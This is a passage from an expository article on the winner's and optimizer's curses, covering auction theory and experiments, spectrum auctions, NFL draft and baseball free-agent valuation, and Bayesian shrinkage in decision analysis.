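Suppose both companies have high estimates 40 percent of the time, both have low ones 40 percent of the time, and each of the two mixed cases occurs 10 percent of the time. The left side is then 0.01 and the right side is 0.16, so the estimates are affiliated. If a company's estimate is high, the probability that its rival's is also high is 80 percent, compared with 20 percent if its own is low. Independent estimates also meet the definition, because they make the two sides equal.

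When estimates can take many values, the inequality has to hold for every pair of levels, not just on average. The mineral-rights model satisfies this condition as long as higher signals are better news about the tract. Some versions in which the companies' errors are correlated also satisfy it.

### Why linked prices are higher

Milgrom and Weber's explanation for the differences in price is now called the linkage principle. The more the price depends on information related to the winner's own estimate, the less the winner gains from a favourable estimate, and the more the seller receives.

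Suppose two companies would make the same bid, but one has a higher estimate of the item's value. In a first-price auction, both would pay the same if they won. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so the company with the higher estimate expects to pay more because its rivals' estimates are probably higher too. A bidder with the lowest possible estimate makes no profit under either rule, so the expected payment starts at the same level in both auctions. It rises faster with the estimate in the second-price auction, which leaves the winner with less profit on average.

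An English auction links the price to the estimates of all the losers. Kagel and Levin give the equilibrium for the uniform example, in which every signal lies within 12 of the true value. The bidder with the lowest signal drops out when the price reaches that signal. This reveals the lowest signal to the other bidders, and each of them drops out at the average of the lowest signal and their own.

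Suppose the tract is worth 100 and four bidders have signals of 92.8, 97.6, 102.4 and 107.2, which are the average values of four signals ranked from lowest to highest. The lowest bidder leaves at 92.8, the next at 95.2 and the third at 97.6, so the winner pays 97.6, though it would have stayed in until 100. The table gives the average equilibrium price of a tract worth 100, away from the ends of the range.

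| Format | 2 bidders | 4 bidders | 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price or Dutch | 92.0 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| Second-price | 96.0 | 96.4 | 97.4 |
| English | 96.0 | 97.6 | 98.5 |

With two bidders, an English auction ends as soon as one drops out, so neither can learn from the other's exit while still bidding, and the price is the same as in a second-price auction. With three or more, the last two bidders can learn about what the item is worth from the prices at which the others dropped out.

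None of these winners overpays on average. The open format makes their estimates more accurate, but the seller gets the benefit. An individual winner in the English auction occasionally pays more than the tract's true value, which in this example never happens to a first-price bidder who follows the equilibrium rule.

### Publishing appraisals

Publishing information raises the price for a similar reason. If the seller could prove that the tract was worth 100, competition would push the price to 100, which is 4.8 more than the seller would get in a first-price auction among four bidders.

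Less complete information also helps. Suppose the seller announces only the lowest signal, 92.8. The bidder with a signal of 102.4 had based its bid on the assumption that its signal was the highest, since otherwise it would lose. On that assumption, the tract is worth 95.2 on average and the lowest signal should be about 88. The announced signal is higher than that, so the bidder raises its estimate to 97.6. The bidder with a signal of 107.2 does have the highest signal and expected the lowest to be 92.8, so it learns nothing new, but it has to bid more because its rivals will. Kagel and Levin calculate that the announcement cuts the winner's expected profit by half.

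Publishing appraisals raises a seller's revenue on average, though a bad appraisal lowers the price of the item it describes. Milgrom and Weber show that publishing only the good appraisals does no better than publishing all of them, because bidders who know the policy treat a missing appraisal as a bad sign. Bidders also have to believe the appraisals, which is more likely when the auction house has a reputation to protect.

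Disclosure reduces bidders' profit because that profit depends more on their information being private than on its being accurate. Milgrom and Weber give the example of two companies that have the same good estimate and a third that has a less accurate estimate known only to itself. In a first-price auction, the two well-informed companies bid away their profit, while the third may still make one.

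### When bidders are overpaying

All of this assumes that bidders already allow for what winning implies. If they don't, the same announcement can lower the price. With four fully cursed bidders, who shade their bids only for competition, the one with a signal of 107.2 bids 101.2. If it learns that the lowest signal is 92.8, it can infer that the tract is worth at most 104.8 and 100 on average, so it no longer has reason to bid 101.2.

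Kagel and Levin tested how public information affects revenue in 1986 by announcing the lowest signal in some auctions. In groups of three or four, where winners mostly made money, the announcement raised the seller's revenue, but by only 38 percent of the predicted amount. In groups of six or seven, it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction instead of raising it by the predicted $1.78. In these larger groups, revenue rose or fell depending on whether the winner had overpaid in the matching auction without an announcement.

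Kagel and Levin's predictions were wrong because they had not realized that a bidder who hears their own signal announced as the lowest should bid unpredictably. The correct predicted rise in revenue is even larger, so the subjects were further from equilibrium than the original figures suggest.

A lower price after disclosure does not mean that the disclosure failed to inform bidders. The price may have fallen because bidders stopped overbidding, a mistake that had benefited the seller.

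### Open bidding in the laboratory

Levin, Kagel and J. F. Richard compared English and first-price auctions in 1996. In the English auctions, the price rose continuously from the lowest possible value. Bidders could see when each rival dropped out, and nobody who dropped out could return. The table shows the results in dollars per auction.

| Experience | Bidders | Maximum signal error | Predicted change in revenue from open bidding | Actual change | Winner's profit, first-price | Winner's profit, English |
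|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4 | 6 | 1.54 | −1.54 | −2.13 | −0.58 |
| Beginners | 4 | 12 | 2.76 | −0.54 | −1.32 | −0.78 |
| Beginners | 4 | 24 | 8.10 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Beginners | 7 | 6 | 0.10 | −1.98 | −3.85 | −1.87 |
| Beginners | 7 | 12 | 1.08 | −1.95 | −3.75 | −1.80 |
| Super-experienced | 4 | 18 | 3.96 | 2.21 | 3.37 | 1.16 |
| Super-experienced | 4 | 30 | 2.98 | 1.20 | 8.45 | 7.25 |
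| Super-experienced | 7 | 18 | 2.85 | −0.25 | 0.76 | 1.01 |

Beginners who were losing money in sealed-bid auctions lost less in open auctions, and the seller received less. Revenue fell in all four comparisons, but only the two falls with a signal error of 6 were statistically significant. Among super-experienced bidders, open bidding brought the seller significantly more in groups of four with a signal error of 18. It made no real difference to revenue in groups of seven, where these bidders still gave away most of their potential profit in sealed-bid auctions.

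Announcing the lowest signal helped bidders more than watching rivals drop out did. In additional English auctions with six beginners, winners lost an average of $1.55 without the announcement and gained $1.56 with it, although the difference was marginally significant. Beginners may have stayed in too long, which would make their exits a poor guide to their signals.

The experienced bidders did not follow the equilibrium rule either. They combined their own signal with the most recent exit price, although in equilibrium only the first exit matters. For the signals in this experiment, the two methods produce almost the same prices. Kagel and Levin point out that bidders can use their simpler method without understanding the winner's curse. It's unclear whether they would keep using it where it worked badly.

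### Published drilling data and royalties

Governments that sell drilling rights can publish the results of test wells, which the Academy compares to an inspection report on a house. Bidders can learn a lot from these results. Wilson, who advised oil companies, recalled in Stanford News' *The bid picture* that he was startled by "how bad their information was".

Kagel and Levin looked for a similar effect in the early Gulf sales. Mead and colleagues had found that even companies without a neighbouring lease earned a higher rate of return on drainage tracts than companies earned on wildcat tracts, although outsiders bidding against a better-informed insider should do worse. Kagel and Levin suggested that information from neighbouring leases had corrected the overbidding that depressed returns on wildcat tracts. Companies may instead have accepted lower returns on wildcat tracts because a discovery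 there would give them an advantage when the government sold the neighbouring ones. The finding is also doubtful, since Hendricks and Porter found that outsiders only broke even on drainage tracts, while wildcat winners made a profit.

Unlike published data, a royalty ties part of the payment to what the tract produces. Suppose the government takes a quarter of each tract's eventual value and companies bid for the rest. With four equilibrium bidders and a tract worth 100, the winner pays an average of 71.4 at the sale and 25 later. The government receives 96.4, compared with 95.2 without the royalty, and the winner's profit falls from 4.8 to 3.6. If the bidders are fully cursed, the government receives 100.9 instead of 101.2, and the winner's loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9. In both cases the total payment moves a quarter of the way towards the true value.

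A royalty works even if nobody knows the true value on the day of the sale. It also partly protects the companies from errors they all share, such as those from a misleading test well. If the whole region produces less than expected, the companies owe less and the government bears that part of the loss.

The example assumes a share of net value, but royalties on revenue can stop companies from developing poor fields. If a field would bring in 100 and cost 80 to develop, a 25 percent royalty on revenue leaves the company with 75, which is less than the development cost, so it will not drill. Setting the royalty high enough to remove most of the risk of overpaying could therefore leave a lot of oil in the ground.

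### The 1994 spectrum auctions

In the early 1990s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) needed a new way to allocate radio frequencies to telephone companies. It had been using lotteries and administrative contests. An early proposal was to auction the licences one at a time, but a company that wanted to cover all of California might spend so much on the southern licence that it could not afford the northern one.

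Milgrom and Wilson, and separately Preston McAfee, proposed selling all the licences at once over many rounds. In each round, companies bid on whichever licences they want, and the auctioneer reveals the bids and names a provisional winner for each licence. The sale ends when nobody wants to raise any bid. Activity rules require companies to keep making serious bids, because otherwise everyone would wait to see what the others did, and nobody would learn anything from the early rounds.

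According to the Academy, the visible rounds apply the linkage principle because companies can revise their estimates as they see what others will pay. The sales that began in 1994 raised about $20 billion, twice the forecast, and many other countries adopted the design. But the revenue is weak evidence for the principle, because nobody sold the same licences by sealed bid for comparison, and high prices could come from well-informed bidders or from bidders who paid too much. Some critics blamed the winner's curse for the high prices in Britain's 2000 sale of mobile licences, which raised about $34 billion.

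The design also created a different way to overpay. Suppose two licences are worth 10 together but only 2 separately. A company that bids 4 on each and loses one to a rival has to pay 4 for a licence worth 2. To avoid this, later auctions let companies bid on packages of licences. Many of them also publish only total demand after each round. The Academy says this is enough to resolve uncertainty about a common value and makes it harder for bidders to manipulate the sale.

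### Where the ranking fails

Milgrom and Weber's ranking applies to auctions of one object with symmetric, risk-neutral bidders. In *On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Perry and Reny (1997) showed that the linkage principle does not extend to sales of several units, using a counterexample of a generalized second-price auction with two bidders and two units.

Ausubel and Cramton (1998) explain in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* that sales of several units also give large bidders a reason to bid for fewer units than they want. Suppose the price of two identical licences rises until demand equals supply. A large company values each licence at 10, and a small company wants only one, which it values at 6. If the large company insists on both, it pays 6 for each and gains 8. If it settles for one at the start, the price stays near zero and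 it gains almost 10. The seller then gets almost nothing, and the second licence goes to the company that values it less. The Academy cites an experiment by Kagel and Levin in which bidders reduced their demand in sealed-bid auctions, and did so considerably more in English auctions.

Risk aversion can also change how auction formats rank by revenue. With private values, it raises bids in a first-price auction but makes no difference in a second-price one. When bidders are both risk-averse and have affiliated estimates, either format may bring in more. Milgrom and Weber still showed that English auctions bring in more than second-price ones, and that disclosing information raises revenue in both, but only for bidders whose aversion to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth.

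Asymmetric information can raise or lower revenue. An insider lowers it if the outsiders have only public information. In Kagel and Levin's 1999 experiment, the outsiders also had private signals, and theory predicts that an insider raises revenue in that case. With super-experienced bidders and a maximum signal error of $18, revenue rose by $1.76 in groups of four and $0.74 in groups of seven, though the second increase was only marginally significant. Beginners without inside information continued to lose money. Kagel and Levin had expected that an insider's presence might make beginners more careful, but it did not.

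Open bidding gives bidders information about value only when they have rivals to watch. Most of the blocks that received bids in the December 2025 and August 2026 Gulf sales had only one bidder. In an English auction, a lone bidder would have learned nothing about the block's value and paid the minimum price. In a sealed-bid sale, a company that isn't sure whether it has competition may bid more than the minimum.

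## Player drafts and free-agent signings

In professional sport, anyone can see which player a team chose, what it gave up to get him, what it paid him and how well he played, whereas an oil company may wait ten years to find out what a lease was worth. Massey and Thaler point out in *The Loser's Curse* (2013) that teams, unlike most other employers, can also follow the players they passed over. Only the scouts' grades stay private, so researchers have to use what teams paid to infer what they expected.

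Teams hire players mainly through drafts and free agency. In a draft, teams take turns choosing young players who are entering the league. The team with the worst record picks first and the champion last, and a player can sign only with the team that picked him. In American football, the National Football League (NFL) draft has seven rounds of about 32 picks each, and teams can trade picks. Free agency is closer to an auction. A player whose contract has ended takes offers from any team and usually accepts the highest.

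A team in a draft mostly chooses alone, working down its own list, so it faces the optimizer's curse. Its rivals' choices also matter, because the team that picks tenth gets a player whom several others have passed over, which suggests that its own estimate may be too high.

### The price of a pick

Massey and Thaler worked out what picks cost from trades made between 1983 and 2008. If a team gives up the 12th and 31st picks to get the 4th, the trade implies that the 4th is worth as much as the other two together. They assumed that a pick's value falls smoothly with its position, and found the curve that best balanced the two sides of 313 trades:

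$$v(t) = e^{-\lambda (t-1)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the pick's number, and the first pick has a value of 1. The best-fitting parameters were λ = 0.146 and β = 0.698. The table shows the resulting values as a percentage of the first pick's, along with a separate estimate for the last eight years.

| Pick | 1983–2008 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 68 | 75 |
| 10 | 51 | 59 |
| 16 | 38 | 46 |
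| 32 | 20 | 25 |
| 64 | 7 | 9 |

The curve fits very closely, partly because teams had begun to use a chart of trade values for picks. Mike McCoy, an engineer who owned part of the Dallas Cowboys, drew it up in 1991 from trades of the previous few years, and it spread as the team's staff moved to other clubs. McCoy wanted to describe what teams gave up for picks, not what the picks were worth. But a manager who followed the chart was safe from criticism, so any mistakes in the early trades could last for decades.

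### What teams got for the price

To value performance, Massey and Thaler sorted each player's season into one of five categories: out of the league, no starts, some starts, regular starter, or selected for the Pro Bowl, the league's all-star game. They looked at how much teams paid veterans in their sixth to eighth seasons, when most had been able to take offers from any team, and how that pay varied with the players' records. A veteran with no starts earned about $0.9 million a year in 2008 dollars, a regular starter $4.8 million and a Pro Bowl player $8.2 million.

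They applied these prices to drafted players' first five seasons and subtracted each player's salary to get the surplus. Surplus matters because the league caps each team's total spending on players, so a team that gets a good player cheaply can afford a better veteran at another position. The figures below are in millions of dollars per season.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance value | 4.10 | 2.53 |
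| Average salary | 3.08 | 1.36 |
| Average surplus | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Median surplus | 0.46 | 0.76 |

First-round players performed better but cost much more. From the first round to the second, performance value fell by 38 percent and salary by 56 percent. The league's rules at the time let teams with high picks spend more on new players, and salaries rose with the allowance.

Within the first round, the first pick had the lowest surplus, and surplus peaked around the end of the round or the start of the next. The size of the increase is less certain. Massey and Thaler's smoothed curve peaks at about 1.2 times the first pick's surplus, while their straight-line estimate for the round rises from about $0.6 million to $1.4 million. They are more confident in the general shape than in the exact values.

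NFL teams gave up about five times as much in trades for the first draft pick as for the 32nd, but got less surplus from it. Massey and Thaler call this the loser's curse. The league gives the first pick to its worst team to help it, but by this measure the pick helps only if the team trades it away. The player chosen first is still the best on average, but not by enough to justify his salary and what teams give up for the pick.

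These results depend on veterans' salaries being a fair measure of performance. If teams overpay veterans, perhaps because of the winner's curse in free agency, first-round picks are an even worse deal. If veterans are worth a sixth less than their pay, for example, the average surplus falls to $0.33 million in the first round and $0.75 million in the second. The salary cap may instead hold veterans' pay below their worth. When Massey and Thaler raised all performance values by 50 percent, surplus fell by about 20 percent from the start of the first round to its end, while the price of a pick fell by about 75 percent. High picks were still overpriced, but the first pick was no longer worth less than the last pick of the round.

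### One early player or two later ones

A second test doesn't use salaries. Massey and Thaler took 8,526 possible trades of a first-round pick for two later ones, at listed exchange rates, and compared how the players turned out. The two later players together started 5.4 more games per season than the one early player, partly because two people can start more games than one. In a stricter version, Massey and Thaler counted only the better of the two later players, who still started 0.83 more games per season than the early player and made the Pro Bowl just as often. This version picks the better player in hindsight, but a team can also watch both players in training and keep the better one.

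Teams trade up because they think they can tell two similar players apart. Massey and Thaler found that a drafted player started more games than the next player chosen at his position 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. That figure covers every round, including late ones where the players may differ little, so it is a weak guide to the first few picks.

Teams had traded up to get 221 of the players in the study. If those teams had known something the others didn't, these players should have done better than others taken at the same point in the draft, but there was no significant difference. The teams' extra enthusiasm for them was apparently mostly error.

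More recent data show a similar pattern. Spill's *How NFL draft position overpromises player potential* describes a study of 2,544 players drafted from 2011 to 2020, which found that performance followed draft position less closely than trade values or rookie salaries implied. The Brighter Side's *NFL teams may be overpaying to move up in the draft*, apparently about the same study, reports that players from the last third of the first round did no better than players from the first third of the second round. The study used season grades, which measure how well someone plays but not what their play is worth in wins or money.

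Some writers nevertheless call the draft efficient. In *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft*, Paine uses the word to mean that a team whose picks beat the average for their draft positions is unlikely to do it again. That can be true even if the prices of those positions are wrong. The lack of repeat success suggests that no team scouts much better than the rest, which makes it hard to justify paying extra to act on one's own scouting.

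### Teams that want a star

Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, argue that Massey and Thaler's conclusion depends on assuming that teams should maximize average surplus. A team might sensibly accept a lower average surplus for a better chance at one extraordinary player.

Suppose an early pick has a 20 percent chance of producing a star, and a team could trade it for two later picks with an 8 percent chance each. Together, the later picks have about a 15 percent chance of producing at least one star. A team that cares only about finding a star should keep the early pick, even if the later players would be a better bargain on average.

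Brill and Wyner found that trade prices are consistent with teams valuing a pick by its chance of producing a player worth at least 19.7 percent of the salary cap. That is more than ten times what each player would get if a team split the cap equally among its 53 players.

Massey and Thaler had tested a milder version of the objection by doubling the value of the roughly seven players each season who make all three main all-star teams. Surplus still rose through the first round. But their calculation assigns value to ordinary starters, who are worth nothing under Brill and Wyner's rule. The two-for-one test doesn't resolve the objection either, because Pro Bowl players are far more common than players worth a fifth of the cap.

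The rare-star rule's threshold can be adjusted until it fits the prices, so a good fit doesn't show that managers think this way. Brill and Wyner concede that overconfidence or coincidence could also explain the fit. It is also hard to believe that a team would give a regular starter no value at all. Still, their objection weakens the case that teams made a mistake. High picks gave poor average value for their price, but that is a mistake only if teams should be seeking average value.

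Results on the field provide a little evidence, since teams want to win however they value stars. Massey and Thaler found that teams whose trades gained surplus later won more games. For 1997 to 2008, their estimate implies about 0.3 extra wins in a 16-game season for a one-standard-deviation improvement in trading. They put the effect at 1.5 wins in the last four years, but those years show the strongest effect in the sample. Teams that trade well may also be better managed in other ways.

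### After the 2011 pay cut

In 2011 a new labour agreement cut the pay of the highest picks. Lower salaries raise surplus, so the first pick should have become a better deal. In a 2012 manuscript of *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler judged that the cuts were small compared with the gap they had found and mainly affected the top three to five picks. Brill and Wyner's data for 2013 to 2023 partly support this judgment. Surplus now peaks earlier than before, around the middle of the first round, but still not at the first pick.

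### Free agents in baseball

Economists first looked for the winner's curse in sport among baseball's free agents. In 1980 James Cassing and Richard Douglas compared players' salaries with the extra revenue their play brought in. Burger and Walters (2006) report in *The Existence and Persistence of a Winner's Curse* that Cassing and Douglas concluded teams had overpaid free agents by 20 percent in the late 1970s. According to a student paper by Mulligan, they found that 28 of 44 contracts lost money.

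Later studies had conflicting results. One estimated overpayment in the late 1980s at up to 40 percent, while three others found that salaries roughly matched the revenue players produced. *Is There a Winner's Curse In The Market For Baseball Players?*, a Caltech paper on the 1990 negotiations, again found overpayment.

The results depend heavily on how researchers value a player. In 1979 the Philadelphia Phillies signed Pete Rose for $806,250 a year. Cassing and Douglas estimated that he was worth $411,698, about half his salary, based on his career slugging average, a measure of power hitting. Burger and Walters instead used a statistic that also covers fielding and base-running. By that measure, Rose added 5.5 wins a year, worth $1.11 million in Philadelphia, which was more than his salary.

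Burger and Walters also accounted for the size of each team's market. They estimate that by the late 1990s an extra win brought in $2.53 million in New York but only $1.01 million in a mid-sized market. The same player can therefore be worth a high salary to one team but not to another, which makes his value partly private.

With these corrections, Burger and Walters found that the average free agent of the late 1970s had earned his team a sizable profit. This counts against the strong version of the winner's curse but doesn't rule out the weak version. They therefore tested whether teams had taken into account the information available to them when they bid.

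A player whose performance varies a lot from year to year is harder to value, so a careful team should bid less for him, as an oil company should for a tract of uncertain value. Burger and Walters found that teams paid too much for inconsistent players in the late 1970s and still did in the late 1990s. Teams in small markets also failed to hold down their bids.

An inconsistent player may be worth more if the team can keep him when he plays well and drop him when he doesn't. But free agents' contracts are large and guaranteed, so a team saves little by dropping the player. The newest contracts Burger and Walters studied began in 1998 and 1999, so their results cannot show whether teams have since learned to offer less for inconsistent players.

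### Other explanations for high salaries

A player's current team may know more than its rivals about his health and motivation. It can match an offer when he is worth the money, so a rival tends to get him when he isn't. Outsiders in the Gulf lease sales similarly lost money on tracts where the neighboring company did not bid. This could explain some bad contracts, but they would still be mistakes, because a team that knows it is at a disadvantage should offer less. Every player in Burger and Walters's early sample changed teams, so it allows no comparison with players who stayed.

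Teams may also pay for popularity. A famous player can sell tickets even when he doesn't help win games, and a study that counts only wins will make him look overpaid. Burger and Walters leave this income out too, so they may understate the profit on stars. Popularity matters less in the NFL, where teams split merchandise revenue equally. Massey and Thaler also found almost the same pattern of surplus among offensive linemen, who attract little attention from fans.

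Collusion would have the opposite effect, making salaries too low. Thaler suggested that baseball's owners had noticed they were overpaying and agreed to stop competing. In the winter of 1986–87, no team bid for Jack Morris, perhaps the best pitcher in his league that decade. Contracts signed during collusion could look like good value even if teams had badly misjudged players' value. Neither of Burger and Walters's samples comes from those years.

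### Selection and overconfidence

Drafted and signed players do worse than their scouts' grades because teams pick players with high grades. Suppose the grades are unbiased, and young players' true abilities and scouts' errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. A player graded 4 points above average will then turn out, on average, to be 2 points above.

A team can overpay for a player if it overestimates how accurate its scouts are. A team that knows their accuracy will expect a player graded 4 to be worth 2 points, and will not be disappointed on average. If it thinks the scouts' errors are half as large as they are, it will expect 3.2. It will also pay too much to move up in the draft. The true expected difference between players graded 4 and 3 is half a point, but the overconfident team expects 0.8, and a team that takes the grades at face value expects a full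 point.

Teams must therefore be making a further mistake when they give up so much for high picks, unless they are trading for a chance at a star. They may trust their scouts too much or forget to correct the grades at all, and the trades alone do not show which error they make. Massey and Thaler favour overconfidence. In an analysis they did not publish in full, scouts predicted exceptional careers too often, and among the players the scouts expected to be superstars, those with higher ratings did not perform better. However, ratings within such a select group may vary too little to show much of a relationship.

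Teams could avoid either mistake without any theory, because the past results for each draft pick are public and already include the effect of selection. In their first five years, first-round players had more seasons without a start (15.3 percent) than seasons in the Pro Bowl (12.8 percent).

Free-agent teams will overpay if they merely neglect the fact that the winning bidder tends to be one that overestimated the player. Baseball Prospectus gives an example in which teams mean to pay $1 million per win. The winning teams' estimates add up to 130 wins, but the players will produce only 100, so each win costs $1.3 million. If every team offers 10 percent less because it thinks its analysis can find bargains, a win still costs $1.17 million. The overpayment for inconsistent players fits this explanation better than general optimism about free agents, which would also raise the price of steady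 players.

Competition does little to correct these prices. A team that thinks the first pick is overpriced can profit only if it owns the pick and finds a buyer, and well-run teams seldom finish last and so seldom own it. A team that does own the pick may be reluctant to sell it for less than the listed price, since fans and reporters also know that price.

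## The optimizer's curse in decision analysis

A firm choosing among its own projects should expect the one it picks to fall short of its forecast, even though the firm, unlike a team that overpays for players, has no rivals bidding against it.

### Early accounts

When Pruitt and Gitman surveyed financial officers at Fortune 500 companies in 1987, 80 percent said revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Rasmusen's *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992) reports that 37 percent thought the overstatement was intentional and 36 percent blamed inexperience.

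K. C. Brown's 1974 note on capital investment projects had already offered an explanation that needs neither. As Rasmusen summarizes it, forecasts for adopted projects will look too optimistic because firms don't adopt projects with low estimates.

Suppose the true values of a firm's proposals follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 million dollars. The estimates are unbiased, with normal errors of the same standard deviation, and the firm accepts every proposal with a positive estimate. The accepted proposals then have an average estimate of 11.3 million and an average true value of 5.6 million. The rejected proposals are, on average, better than their estimates by the same amount, but the firm never carries them out, so its records contain only the shortfalls. A minimum standard is enough to produce this selection effect, even if the firm doesn't rank its proposals.

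J. Richard Harrison and James March described the effect in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). A postdecision surprise is the actual result of a decision minus the estimated result, so a negative surprise is a disappointment. Smith and Winkler credited both earlier works in their 2006 article. They thought decision analysts still did not appreciate the effect, and suggested that it might explain why executives distrust analysts' recommendations. An executive who has seen many recommended projects fall short may suspect the analysts of optimism even if their estimates are unbiased.

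### The proof

Let μ stand for an option's true value and *V* for its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate *c*, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value *b*, for best. They may or may not be the same option. The proof takes three lines:

1. μ<sub>c</sub> ≤ μ<sub>b</sub>, because no option is truly worth more than *b*.
2. *V*<sub>c</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>b</sub>, because no option has a higher estimate than *c*.
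3. Therefore μ<sub>c</sub> − *V*<sub>c</sub> ≤ μ<sub>b</sub> − *V*<sub>b</sub>, and the right-hand side averages zero.

The last step works because the true values alone determine which option is *b*, so its unbiased estimate has an average error of zero. The estimation errors, however, help determine which option is *c*.

The proof assumes only that each estimate is right on average whatever the true values are, so the errors need not be normal, independent or equally large. The expected disappointment is zero only if the chosen option always has the same true value and the same estimate as the truly best option. This happens, for example, when one option is so far ahead that its estimate is always the highest.

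Rearranging the same terms splits the expected disappointment into two parts:

$$E[V_c-\mu_c] = E[V_c-V_b] + E[\mu_b-\mu_c].$$

The first part is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds the truly best option's estimate. The second is the value the chooser gives up by sometimes picking the wrong option. Only the second part is a real loss, and it is zero if all the options are equally good.

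### The corrected example

Tim Nieman, of Geomatrix Consultants, alerted Smith and Winkler to the mistake in their simulation of three evenly spaced options. The table compares some of the original figures with the corrected ones from 2007, measured in standard deviations of the estimates' errors.

| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment, original | Expected disappointment, corrected | Difference | Chance of choosing the best option |
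|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler did not say what the mistake was. The original figures match the first part of the sum above to within about 0.01, so the simulation probably subtracted the true value of the best option, rather than that of the chosen option, from the chosen estimate. If so, the difference between the two columns is roughly the value lost through wrong choices. That loss is largest at a spacing of around 0.8. It is smaller at closer spacings because a wrong choice loses little value, and at wider spacings because wrong choices are rare.

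Ben-Haim reprinted the original figures in lecture notes dated 2019, twelve years after the correction. Anyone who relies on them will conclude that the curse almost disappears at a spacing of two, but the correct figure there is about four times as large.

### Shrinkage

To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their instructions, in which the analyst describes the plausible true values with a prior distribution, describes how accurate the estimates are, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value given all the estimates. The firm then ranks the options by these revised values.

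If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the revised value is a weighted average. Let *m* be the prior mean, *t* the standard deviation of the true values, and *s* the standard deviation of the error. Then

$$E[\mu \mid V] = \frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\,m + \frac{t^2}{s^2+t^2}\,V.$$

The correction moves a noisy estimate most of the way to the prior mean and a precise one hardly at all. Its direction doesn't depend on the distributions being normal. Rasmusen proves that the expected true value lies between the estimate and the prior mean for any symmetric distributions that are flat or have a single peak, provided the errors can range at least as widely as the true values.

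Suppose a firm estimates the values of ten options. The true values and the estimation errors each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of the ten averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Shrinking that estimate toward the mean halves it to 1.09, which is also the chosen option's average true value, so a firm that uses the revised figure is right on average.

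The firm still gets about 70 percent of the possible gain by relying on its noisy estimates, since an option picked at random would be worth zero on average and a firm that knew all the true values would get 1.54.

Unlike the raw estimates, the shrunken estimates are biased for a given true value. If an option's true value is 2, its raw estimates average 2, but its shrunken estimates average only 1. Smith and Winkler explain that raw estimates are right on average among options with the same true value, while shrunken estimates are right on average among options with the same estimate. When the firm chooses, it knows the estimates but not the true values, so it needs the second property.

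### When the correction changes the decision

In the ten-option example, shrinkage changes the forecast but not which option wins. All ten options have the same prior and error size, so the formula gives every estimate the same weight and their ranking stays the same.

The ranking can change if some estimates are more accurate than others. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the true values have a standard deviation of 5. One option has an estimate of 10, with an error standard deviation of 10, so its estimate gets a weight of 25/125 and shrinks to 2. Another has an estimate of 8, with an error standard deviation of 2, so its estimate gets a weight of 25/29 and shrinks only to 6.9. The second option now ranks higher, and the first would need an estimate of about 34 to match it.

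A firm that ranks options by raw estimates therefore tends to choose the ones it knows least about. New technologies and unfamiliar markets have an advantage over routine investments because their estimates have larger errors and so are more often very high.

Even when the ranking stays the same, the firm may have to decide whether the best new option beats what it already has. Rasmusen analyses a manager whose current policy earns a known profit of 100, while new policies would earn 90 on average. The true profits of new policies and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 15. The manager should then reject any new policy with an estimate below 110, since halving the distance between 110 and 90 gives exactly 100. The general rule, with *k* for the known profit, is

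$$\text{lowest acceptable estimate} = k + \frac{s^2}{t^2}(k-m).$$

The threshold is 101 when the error has a standard deviation of 5, and 171 when the standard deviation is 40. In the second case, the manager would be right to turn down a policy with an estimate of 150, even though it would look like a large improvement to an outsider.

Rasmusen offers this as a possible reason why companies demand high returns from new investments. Hayes and Garvin had complained in the *Harvard Business Review* that some firms required 30 percent or more before tax while earning less than 20 percent. A manager might also set a high threshold to avoid blame or to offset exaggeration by staff, so one can't infer the motive from the threshold alone. The argument also requires that the current policy be better than the average new one and that its profit be known. If the firm had only an estimate of its current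 profit, it would need to shrink that estimate too. And if it could try a new policy cheaply and drop it quickly, it might do better to experiment.

Rasmusen notes that managers can learn the right threshold by trial and error, without understanding why it works. But then they and their staff may not know who has made the correction. If the analysts have already shrunk their estimates, a manager who applies the higher threshold corrects for the same bias again, much as Atlantic's departments did when each lowered the same bids.

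### Errors that options share

The formula above treats each option separately, so it can give badly wrong results when the estimates share an error. Suppose a company has two plans for developing one oil field. Before any study, it regards their true values as independent, each with a standard deviation of $10 million. Both estimates use the same figure for the oil in place, which adds a shared error with a standard deviation of $20 million. Each estimate also has its own error, with a standard deviation of $5 million. One plan's estimate is $10 million higher than the other's.

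If the company adjusts each estimate separately, each deserves a weight of 100/(100 + 400 + 25), or 0.19, and the gap between the plans shrinks from 10 million to 1.9 million. But the shared error cancels when the company compares the plans, so the gap itself deserves a weight of 0.8, which leaves 8 million. If the better-looking plan required an extra payment of 5 million that the estimates left out, the company should pay it, though it would refuse if it relied on the separate calculations.

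Smith and Winkler's method covers this case because it starts with a joint distribution for all the options and errors. But the analyst then has to specify how the errors are related as well as how large they are.

### Choices in a decision tree

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur. To value the tree, an analyst works backwards from the final payoffs, averaging over the chance events and taking the highest value at each choice. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, showed that this method overestimates the value of the whole tree when the final payoffs are estimates.

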